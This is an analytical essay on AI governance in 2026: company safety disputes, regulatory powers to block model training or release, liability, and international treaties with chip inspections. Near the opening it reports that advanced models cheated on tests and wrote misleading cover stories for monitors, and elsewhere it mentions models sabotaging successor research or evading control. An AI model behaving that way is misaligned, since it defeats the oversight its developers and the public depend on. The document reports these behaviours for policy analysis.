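They worried partly because reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and a more capable model is better at finding ways to cheat. Sources also told Mills that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Several employees feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold back "even when it costs us".

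Mills had many sources, all anonymous in the article, so the report is good evidence of a serious internal dispute but cannot show how many employees share these fears. The dispute also involves senior staff. Fortune quotes Anthropic as saying that some of its senior leaders and many employees had signed a letter calling for more coordination on the pace of AI development.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and warned that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", Digital Market Reports wrote. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

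A resignation can alert the public, but it also removes a critic from the company. The people who remain may be more comfortable with the risk, and they will make the next go/no-go decision. Resignations are therefore most useful if regulators or customers respond to them, or if so many people leave that the company cannot do the work.

A company can also weaken its internal critics by reorganising them. The *Financial Times* reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Outsiders cannot easily settle such a dispute, but evaluators embedded in the company might be able to.

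Outside critics have tried to add to the pressure on AI companies. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the statement accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that the organisers also cited the company's decision to drop its pledge to pause. Steven Pinker signed the statement, even though he thinks the danger from superintelligence is mostly a fantasy.

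Twelve days later, Amodei defended Anthropic's strategy in his essay. He conceded that the company had "made many mistakes", but argued that its record supported the strategy as a whole and that it had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. To keep that promise, the company's leaders would first have to give up a belief their business depends on, and Bénabou's model of groupthink suggests that this would be hard.

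### Does a "race to the top" make the race safer?

Amodei hopes Anthropic can improve its rivals' behaviour as well as its own. In what he calls the *race to the top*, a successful company adopts good safety practices and competition pushes others to copy them. Rivals can use the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and its risk reports help the public judge the whole industry. He says recruitment is a strong influence too. He asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he has found that those companies then take much more interest in the practice.

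Some evidence suggests that practices spread this way. Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within nine months. According to GovAI, such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. OpenAI began its pilot with embedded evaluators about two months after Anthropic committed to hosting them. But OpenAI had its own reason for the pilot, since it had already invited METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

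Anthropic's pledge to pause was probably its most expensive commitment. Its rivals did not adopt it, and Anthropic removed it from its own policy. Competition for staff and customers may encourage companies to publish reports and give evaluators access, but a company that stops work gives its rivals an advantage that praise is unlikely to offset.

In the blog post *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic tries to lead in capability to pull other companies towards better practices, but its success also pushes them to build superintelligence sooner. He thinks this is a poor bargain because he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. He also suspects that some applicants praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which could mislead its rivals about what recruits care about.

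Amodei accepts part of this objection. He acknowledges "a real tension", because a leading company has more influence over its rivals but also accelerates the field. The two sides disagree about which effect is larger and, in part, about how safe good practice can make a superhuman system.

Whether Anthropic's presence lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on how much sooner it makes superhuman AI arrive and how much the race to the top cuts the risk. Nobody has measured either effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each extra year of research before superhuman AI arrives cuts the risk by 10%. If Anthropic's presence makes that AI arrive a year earlier, the race to the top must cut the risk by more than 10% to lower it overall. If the AI arrives two years earlier, the cut must be more than 19%.

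Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic could influence its rivals from second place, and Amodei agrees that this would work to some extent. If leading cut the risk by 15% through better practices but brought superhuman AI forward by a year, the overall risk would be about 6% lower than if Anthropic did not exist. If being a close second cut the risk by 12% and brought the date forward by only three months, the overall risk would be about 10% lower. With these numbers Anthropic should give up the lead, even though it would have less influence. It should keep the lead if its rivals would largely ignore a company in second place, or if they would reach superhuman AI just as soon without it.

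## Can a government block training or release?

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause by rewriting its own policy. A company cannot rewrite a law, so legal limits are harder to escape. But a government can block training or release only if a law gives it that power. Most AI laws passed so far require companies to disclose what they are doing and let them decide whether to train or release a model.

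### Five tools, from weakest to strongest

| Tool | Who decides | On what evidence | At which stage | If the regulator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The developer | Its own tests | Usually release | The model goes ahead |
| Mandatory testing | The developer, after the tests | Tests by an agency or approved outsiders | Usually release | Depends on the law |
| Power to block | An official or a court | A finding that the model is too dangerous | Any stage the law covers | The model goes ahead |
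| Licence | The regulator | The developer's case that the model is safe | Before the licensed step | The model waits |
| Ban | The legislature | A judgement about a whole class of systems | Usually before training | The ban stays in force |

The biggest difference is between a power to block and a licensing requirement. To block a model, a regulator has to notice the danger, gather evidence and act in time. Under a licensing requirement, the developer has to wait until the regulator decides. An understaffed agency would therefore let nearly everything through if it only had the power to block, and would hold up nearly everything, including safe models, if developers needed a licence.

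Mandatory testing may or may not give a government the power to block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposal for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, to test frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The requirement's effectiveness would therefore depend on whether CAISI had enough staff to test models on time.

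### What current law allows

The European Union can block a model from its market. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model and ask the developer to restrict its availability in the European market or withdraw it. If the developer refuses, the Office can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

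The Act applies less clearly to training, because it exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, also covers development. In its safety and security chapter, companies promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The AI Office can question that judgement. OpenAI told the AI Office about the attack on Hugging Face, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* suggests that regulators may have been lucky to hear of it.

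California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a disclosure law. It applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. All developers of such models must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, but no official can order it to stop training or releasing a model. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

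New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. The legislature first passed a version that banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models, but the governor negotiated the ban's removal. Illinois has gone further than either state by requiring independent audits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

China comes closest to requiring a licence. Under its 2023 rules on generative AI, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. This is formally a filing, but in practice regulators test the model and the company waits for them to accept it. However, regulators test mostly for forbidden content, such as political criticism. The rules also exempt models that a company does not offer to the Chinese public,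 so a misaligned model that helped with research inside a Chinese laboratory would not need this approval.

### The main bill before Congress

In the United States, Republican Jay Obernolte, Democrat Lori Trahan and four other members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill to strengthen oversight of advanced AI, on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill is pending in a House committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). After the Hugging Face attack, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

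The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) combines three of the five tools. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks and report on their models. The largest would also have to hire an *independent verification organisation*, a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department, to examine their safety measures at least every six months. The assessments would cover internal use as well as release. The assessor could recommend changes but could not block a model. If it found an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have to tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours.

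The secretary could then suspend a model's development, internal use or release. The process has strict time limits:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary finding and issues a provisional order. It takes effect at once and lasts at most 45 days.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request.
3. While the provisional order is still in force, the secretary can replace it with a final order, which lasts 90 days.
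4. The secretary can renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, but needs a new finding each time.

If the developer asks for a hearing on the last possible day and the secretary takes the full 30 days, only five days remain to issue the final order. Without a renewal, the two orders together last at most 135 days. If officials are slow or lose interest, the developer can start again.

The orders would be powerful while they last. A company that violated one could face penalties of $10 million a day, and an executive who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. An order would also cover later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs, so a company could not get round it by distilling the model. Courts could review a provisional order before the final one only on constitutional grounds, and could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

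Much would depend on the meaning of "imminent". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending". This arguably means that the risk must exist now, even if the harm would come later. A secretary who read the words that way could stop a training run years before any disaster, but one who read them narrowly might have to wait until an accident was close.

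The assessors would apply a different standard, asking whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. As in Growiec and Prettner's calculations, the answer would depend heavily on attitudes to risk. Two honest assessors with different values could therefore reach opposite verdicts on a model even if they agreed on every fact about it.

The bill would also bar federal officials, including the president, from restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through one of these orders. The president could therefore not use the Defense Production Act for this purpose. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Act might already allow the president to stop private training runs by taking control of the computing power they need, though whether the courts would allow this is disputed.

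States would also lose the power to impose new duties on developers to disclose risks, submit to audits or report incidents. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that similar wording in a June draft could override the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The Republican Chip Roy called this kind of override a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

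### Anthropic's changing proposals

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) compared frontier models to aircraft. He wanted independent testers to check each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. He thought AI might later need stricter rules if it came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

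In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson said it represented the company's June proposals, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The draft would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. A judge would also have to agree, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

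Governments regulate aircraft differently. A manufacturer has to show that a new airliner is safe before it can carry passengers, so the government doesn't have to convince a judge that a crash is imminent. The court test might work for a model that was about to help someone release a virus. It would work badly for a model that might be sabotaging research on its successors, because the government could have good evidence that the model was misaligned without being able to identify an imminent accident.

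Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that Anthropic’s draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company said it would revise the draft after similar criticism from other safety advocates.

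Amodei's November essay was considerably stronger. Amodei set out five principles for a law:

- **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would also have to test the models.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to host them.
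- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** Companies would have to observe a waiting period before using a much stronger model to build later ones.
- **Pacing the frontier.** Companies would slow down enough for safety work to keep up with capabilities.

In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei also wants the government to be able to block internal training and deployment, as well as commercial releases, if they present "an unacceptable risk to the public". That is a lower threshold than imminent disaster and applies before release. But these are principles in an essay, and the October draft shows how much can change when a company turns its principles into a bill. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for the principles outside Anthropic.

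### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has so far preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

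The Accord gives nobody the power to stop a model. It could still matter, because companies that have agreed to outside audits will find it harder to argue that audits are unworkable. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

| Law or proposal | Status | Training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
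| EU AI Act | In force | Notification; voluntary promises under the code | Unclear; voluntary promises under the code | Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Published safety framework | Regular risk summaries | Published report |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Disclosure, much as in California | Disclosure | Disclosure |
| China's generative AI rules | In force | No approval needed | No approval needed | Approval in practice |
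| FRONTIER Act | Before Congress | Secretary can suspend | Secretary can suspend | Secretary can suspend |
| Anthropic's October draft | Under revision | No clear power | Possibly, as a "use" of the model | Court can block |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | No power to block | No power to block | No power to block |
| Amodei's November principles | Essay | Government could block | Government could block | Government could block |

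No Western law in force clearly lets an official halt a training run because the model is dangerous. The FRONTIER Act would change that in the United States, but a developer still wouldn't need permission to start training.

### A board that has to vote yes

Hastings-Woodhouse's 2025 design for a single AI project run by the US government would require such permission. Congress would give an oversight board of technical experts the legal authority to approve or refuse major steps, especially training a new model or expanding an existing model's permissions. A decision would work roughly like this:

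1. Technical staff report at regular intervals, such as every quarter, each time effective compute grows by a set factor, and whenever a model shows a capability on an agreed list. They report well before a model reaches the level that would stop the project.
2. A separate team estimates the chance of a catastrophe.
3. The technical team presents a safety case for the next step.
4. The board votes. Dangerous or hard-to-reverse steps need a supermajority.
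5. If the vote fails, the project does not take the step.

Suppose the board has nine members and needs six votes to approve a training run. If five vote yes, three vote no and one is ill, training does not start. Under the FRONTIER Act, the same split among officials would probably leave the model running, because someone would have to be confident enough to order it stopped.

The board can act only on what it is told. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests an emergency channel like CRITIC, which US intelligence agencies set up in 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagreed with a decision could also have someone argue their case anonymously, and the project would have to record and resolve the dispute.

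A weakness of this design is that the government would own the project and would probably have started it to get ahead of its rivals. A board that refused to approve the next model would be telling the president to give up that lead. Legal authority from Congress would help the board resist pressure, but a president who appointed its members could choose people unlikely to refuse. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralise AI development. A legislature could set up a similar board to license private companies, and that board might be more independent because the government would not own the models.

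### Could the courts stop development?

Some opponents of the AI companies have gone to court without waiting for Congress to act. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings from the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity. SpaceX's AI division and three of the other companies are also defendants in the customers' antitrust lawsuit, which accuses them of slowing down.

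If the nonprofits won everything they asked for, a judge would impose something close to a ban. The judge would have to decide which models the ban covered and when it should end, questions a legislature is better equipped to answer. The lawsuit may fail before that point, because California's unfair competition law requires private plaintiffs to show that they have already lost money or property, which is difficult when the main harm is a future catastrophe.

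People harmed by AI can also sue for damages, which gives companies a financial reason to be careful. That reason is too weak for a very large catastrophe, because no company can pay more than it has. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company worth $1 trillion expects to earn $20 billion by deploying a model with a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, but the company can lose only about $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is about $10 billion and it still expects to profit from deployment.

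| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average damage to society | 1% × $5 trillion | $50 billion |
| Average cost to the company | 1% × $1 trillion | $10 billion |
| The company's gain | | $20 billion |

The company deploys even though the average damage is more than twice its gain. Its average cost would still be $10 billion if the possible damage were $100 trillion, and if the catastrophe killed everyone, nobody could sue it.

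The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Suppose the example also includes a 10% chance of such a minor accident. An extra award of $400 billion would add $40 billion to the company's average cost, matching the average damage to society. But for the $100 trillion catastrophe, the award would have to be $9.9 trillion, almost ten times what the company is worth. Liability can therefore deter many harms, including some very serious ones, but a government has to act beforehand to prevent the largest.

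### Objections to giving governments this power

Critics often say that safety rules protect the companies that ask for them. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The concern, as Ojha explains in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, is that a large laboratory can afford lawyers, auditors and former regulators, while a small one struggles with the cost. Ojha still finds it strange to leave the release of a dangerous model entirely to the company that made it.

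Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting small companies. The FRONTIER Act would require independent verification only from developers that had earned more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, so it would do little to keep out start-ups. But companies can also capture a law by weakening it, and Hashim thinks Anthropic's commercial interests weakened its October draft.

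The assessors could also be captured by the developers they assess, because the FRONTIER Act would let each developer choose its own assessor. The Institute for Security and Technology counts only about five frontier laboratories, so an assessor that lost one client could lose a fifth of the market. The bill would let officials revoke an assessor's licence if the assessor lost its independence or models it had verified proved too dangerous. That is a deterrent, but revoking a licence after a model has proved dangerous may be too late. The institute suggests that government staff could do the assessments faster and more independently.

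Officials could also use the power arbitrarily, for example to punish a company the president disliked. The secretary of commerce is a political appointee and, under the FRONTIER Act, could overrule the department's own AI experts, though the bill requires written reasons, a hearing and notice to Congress within three days. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgements while the science of risk assessment is so weak, but would still rather the government make them than trust companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

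The AI Futures Project points out that a cap on research computing leaves less room for abuse than a limit on risk, because the cap applies equally to every company while the risk limit depends on someone's estimate. A regulator might also have to approve a risk limit like the Project's example, which allows each company an average 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. If three companies ran that risk independently, the total chance of catastrophe would reach about 40% in 17 months. For comparison, US aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours.

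Governments may also lack the expertise to judge frontier models. UK AISI is one of the most capable government testers, and it failed to foresee what Mythos 5 would do in its own test. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, defends licensed private assessors partly on these grounds, arguing that their methods can change faster than technical standards written into law. Weak expertise is a good reason not to rely on a power to block, since officials who can't recognise a dangerous model won't stop it. It is a weaker objection to licensing, where the developer has to provide the evidence, but a regulator still has to recognise poor evidence.

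Finally, developers might move abroad, or foreign rivals might overtake them. The EU's rules apply to any company that sells its models in Europe, wherever it trains them, but they do little about a model that a foreign laboratory keeps in-house. The AI Futures Project argues that American limits would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. That would probably reduce the disadvantage of acting alone but not remove it. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an agreement between the two countries.

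## Can rival states agree not to build, and check one another?

A national law binds only the developers that its government can reach. If the United States blocked a dangerous training run and China did not, China would then decide whether to build superhuman AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, developers in other countries would probably catch up within a couple of years.

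### How much time does a lead buy?

In his September essay, Amodei argued that companies in democratic countries could slow down enough to gain an extra year or two for safety research without giving up the American lead. He also wants governments to coordinate with China as far as possible while keeping their export controls on advanced chips.

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* argues that those controls matter because much of the lead comes from computing power. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, the paper cites an estimate that the Chinese chip maker Huawei would reach only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese laboratories have stayed close to the frontier anyway, partly with smuggled chips and partly by using American chips in foreign data centres.

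A six-month lead would give American companies only six extra months if China kept working at full speed. If they worked at half speed, they would take 12 months to do six months' work before China caught up. If they worked at a quarter of full speed, China would catch up sooner, and they would still gain six months. If China slowed by a quarter because it had weaker American models to copy, the half-speed slowdown could last 24 months and gain 12. Amodei's year or two therefore requires either a longer lead than Scher and colleagues estimated or measures that hold China back.

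Lifland expects safety research to need far longer than that. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate a long international slowdown. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would have American companies resume work, but as slowly as they could without losing.

How much an agreement with China matters depends on how long alignment will take. If a year or two of extra research is enough, an agreement would be useful but perhaps not essential, but if alignment takes ten years, no plausible lead over China would be long enough to finish the work without one.

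They also differ on how bad it would be to lose the lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities the lead must cover, how large it must be and how long it must last. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy and alliances. If the United States would not control it, both countries would be better off if neither built it, though each would still need a way to check that the other was not doing so.

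### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues at MIRI wrote the full text of an agreement that would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. The United States and China would lead it and try to bring in every other country.

The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft limits the number of calculations in a training run and the number of chips in one place. Its unit for chips is the Nvidia H100, and sixteen of these cost about $500,000 in 2025.

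| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| New training run above 10²⁴ calculations | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ | Forbidden |
| Other training above 10²² | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training below 10²² | No approval needed |
| Owning chips equal to more than 16 H100s in one cluster | Only at a declared site that inspectors can visit |

The treaty's limits are strict enough to forbid training another DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024 that took about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. Between 50 and 100 models were already above the limit by mid-2025. Under the treaty, people could keep using those models but could not retrain them heavily.

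A training run in the middle range would need the consent of both leading powers:

1. The developer's government reports the run in advance, with the code, the data and an estimate of the calculations.
2. American and Chinese inspectors at the site check that the code uses only methods on an approved list.
3. Both sides approve the run in writing. Either can refuse.
4. An international technical body monitors the run, and can pause it if the model shows worrying abilities or behaviour.

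This is a real control, because training cannot start until the inspectors act. It also lets each country obstruct the other's harmless projects. The treaty's council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and each could also veto the technical body's decisions. The head of that body could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

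The most controversial part is a ban on research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, or that would lead to better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Officials would check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they worked and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical. They concede that a few people exploring a different kind of AI on ordinary computers might go unnoticed.

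Countries that stayed out of the treaty could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them, which would give them a reason to join. If a country broke the rules, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and if those failed, they could disrupt its project. Its chips would be easier to disable because, under the treaty, they would already be gathered at known sites.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposed treaty, the United States would give up its lead, everyone would lose some benefits of better AI, inspections might reveal secrets, and governments could abuse their new power to track chips and researchers. They also say that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist, and suggest building up to it in stages.

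### What inspectors could see

Inspectors cannot see an algorithm from outside a building, but they can see chips, buildings and electricity use. Checking the treaty would involve roughly these steps:

1. **Register new chips at the factory.** Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Only one company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing them. China's own chip industry is growing, however, so inspectors would need access there too.
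2. **Find the chips already in use.** Governments would combine sales records, satellite images, electricity data and tips from whistleblowers.
3. **Gather them at declared sites.** Each country would have 120 days to do this and would then update its register at least every 90 days.
4. **Check what the chips are doing.** Inspectors could install cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to confirm that it matched. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables could keep chips to permitted work.

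The next table extends a calculation in the draft to larger clusters. It assumes that the chips run at half their theoretical speed and the work divides perfectly among them, so real times for large clusters would be somewhat longer.

| Size of cluster, in H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ calculations | How easy it is to find |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | Probably very hard |
| 100 | 4 months | Hard |
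| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Easy |

Large data centres are easy to find, but inspectors would have to monitor them continuously because one could finish a forbidden run in an afternoon. A hidden cluster of about 1,000 chips is a harder problem because intelligence agencies might miss it. Its owner could break the limit within two weeks, though the resulting model would probably not be dangerous by itself, because the draft sets the limit well below the level expected to be dangerous. A run 100 times larger would take the same cluster more than three years.

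That safety margin shrinks as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ calculations today would need 10²⁴ in a little over four years. Some advances come faster. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computing power needed about sevenfold. The main reason for the research ban is that, if research continued, inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers.

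*Distributed training*, which spreads one run across many sites, would also weaken the checks. A developer with 63 hidden sites of 16 chips each would have about 1,000 chips, and no single building would look suspicious. The draft counts chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, but someone would have to discover that the sites were connected. Slow links between sites make distributed training less efficient, and the draft would ban research that overcame this limit.

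The most serious weakness is probably computing done after training. A model can often solve harder problems when given more computing power as it runs, and a model that can do AI research can help produce better algorithms. Neither requires a large training run. In 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that running existing models did not obviously speed up AI development much, so a treaty could concentrate on training. That has changed, and Amodei now says that AI's ability to help build the next generation is the main reason progress has accelerated since the summer of 2026.

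A treaty signed today would therefore have to distinguish a model serving customers from the same model doing forbidden research. Slow cables would not help inspectors tell them apart, because both are ordinary uses of a finished model. Inspectors would need to know something about the work itself, which might include trade secrets or military plans. Scher and colleagues warned that this checking would become harder, and perhaps impossible, the longer governments waited.

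Older treaties give some reason for optimism. START I, the 1991 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to reduce nuclear weapons, led to hundreds of inspections in its first few years. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities. But when governments limited nuclear tests in 1963, they left out underground tests because these were hard to detect. With AI, they might similarly restrict only the giant training runs they can detect, and leave out research and internal use.

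### A slower race, or a threat of sabotage?

The AI Futures Project wants an agreement that slows AI development without halting it. In its scenario *AI 2040*, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The Project calls this Plan A and offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a joint system of regulation with China as the plan's "linchpin".

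Plan A also relies on openness about research. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* summarises the benefit as learning what is dangerous and then not doing it. The plan would let many companies and countries catch up until they were near the frontier. Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, explains that the aim is to ensure no state could safely break the deal by suddenly using a large cluster to build superintelligence.

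In the scenario, the economy still roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Governments might find this deal easier to accept than MIRI's halt, because they would keep most of the growth. But many countries would be close to superintelligence for years. If the deal collapsed, they would be closer to building it than under MIRI's treaty, and they would have learned the methods through the deal's openness.

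Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would have states rely on the threat of sabotage instead of a treaty. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. States would begin with spying and covert sabotage, and would bomb a rival's data centres only as a last resort. The scheme needs no trust and could start without negotiation.

However, threatening sabotage requires states to judge a rival's progress correctly and in time. Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to punish an attack that everyone can see, but sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, when the evidence may be a few intercepted messages and unusual electricity use. A state that acted too early could start a war over a harmless model, and one that waited until it was sure could act too late. Faster self-improvement would make the timing harder. The threat would also encourage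 states to hide their data centres or put them underground, which would make them harder for treaty inspectors to find.

MIRI's draft treaty, like a policy of sabotage, ultimately relies on the threat of disruption. But a treaty adds limits that both sides have agreed on and inspectors who can report whether anyone has broken them, which makes a mistaken attack less likely. If a treaty proved impossible, the threat of sabotage might still discourage the largest projects, but using it to enforce unwritten limits would be dangerous.

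### What governments have agreed so far

No agreement in force limits how capable an AI system any country may build. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. This is a more modest request than a pause.

In September, the United States proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents. It kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up the system. They also started a regular dialogue, called the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in the American text and the "AI Dialogue" in the Chinese text (*U.S. And China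 Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, so the American title does not mean that the talks are mainly about superhuman systems.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two countries also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

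A hotline could still prevent a disaster. If AI agents from an American laboratory attacked a Chinese power grid by themselves, a quick call might persuade Beijing that Washington had not ordered it. But a government can pass on only what it knows. In July, OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until at least nine days after it began, so officials would have had nothing to say on a hotline for most of that time.

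Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). More than a week later, neither side had explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). In the week of the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The two leaders planned to meet again in December.

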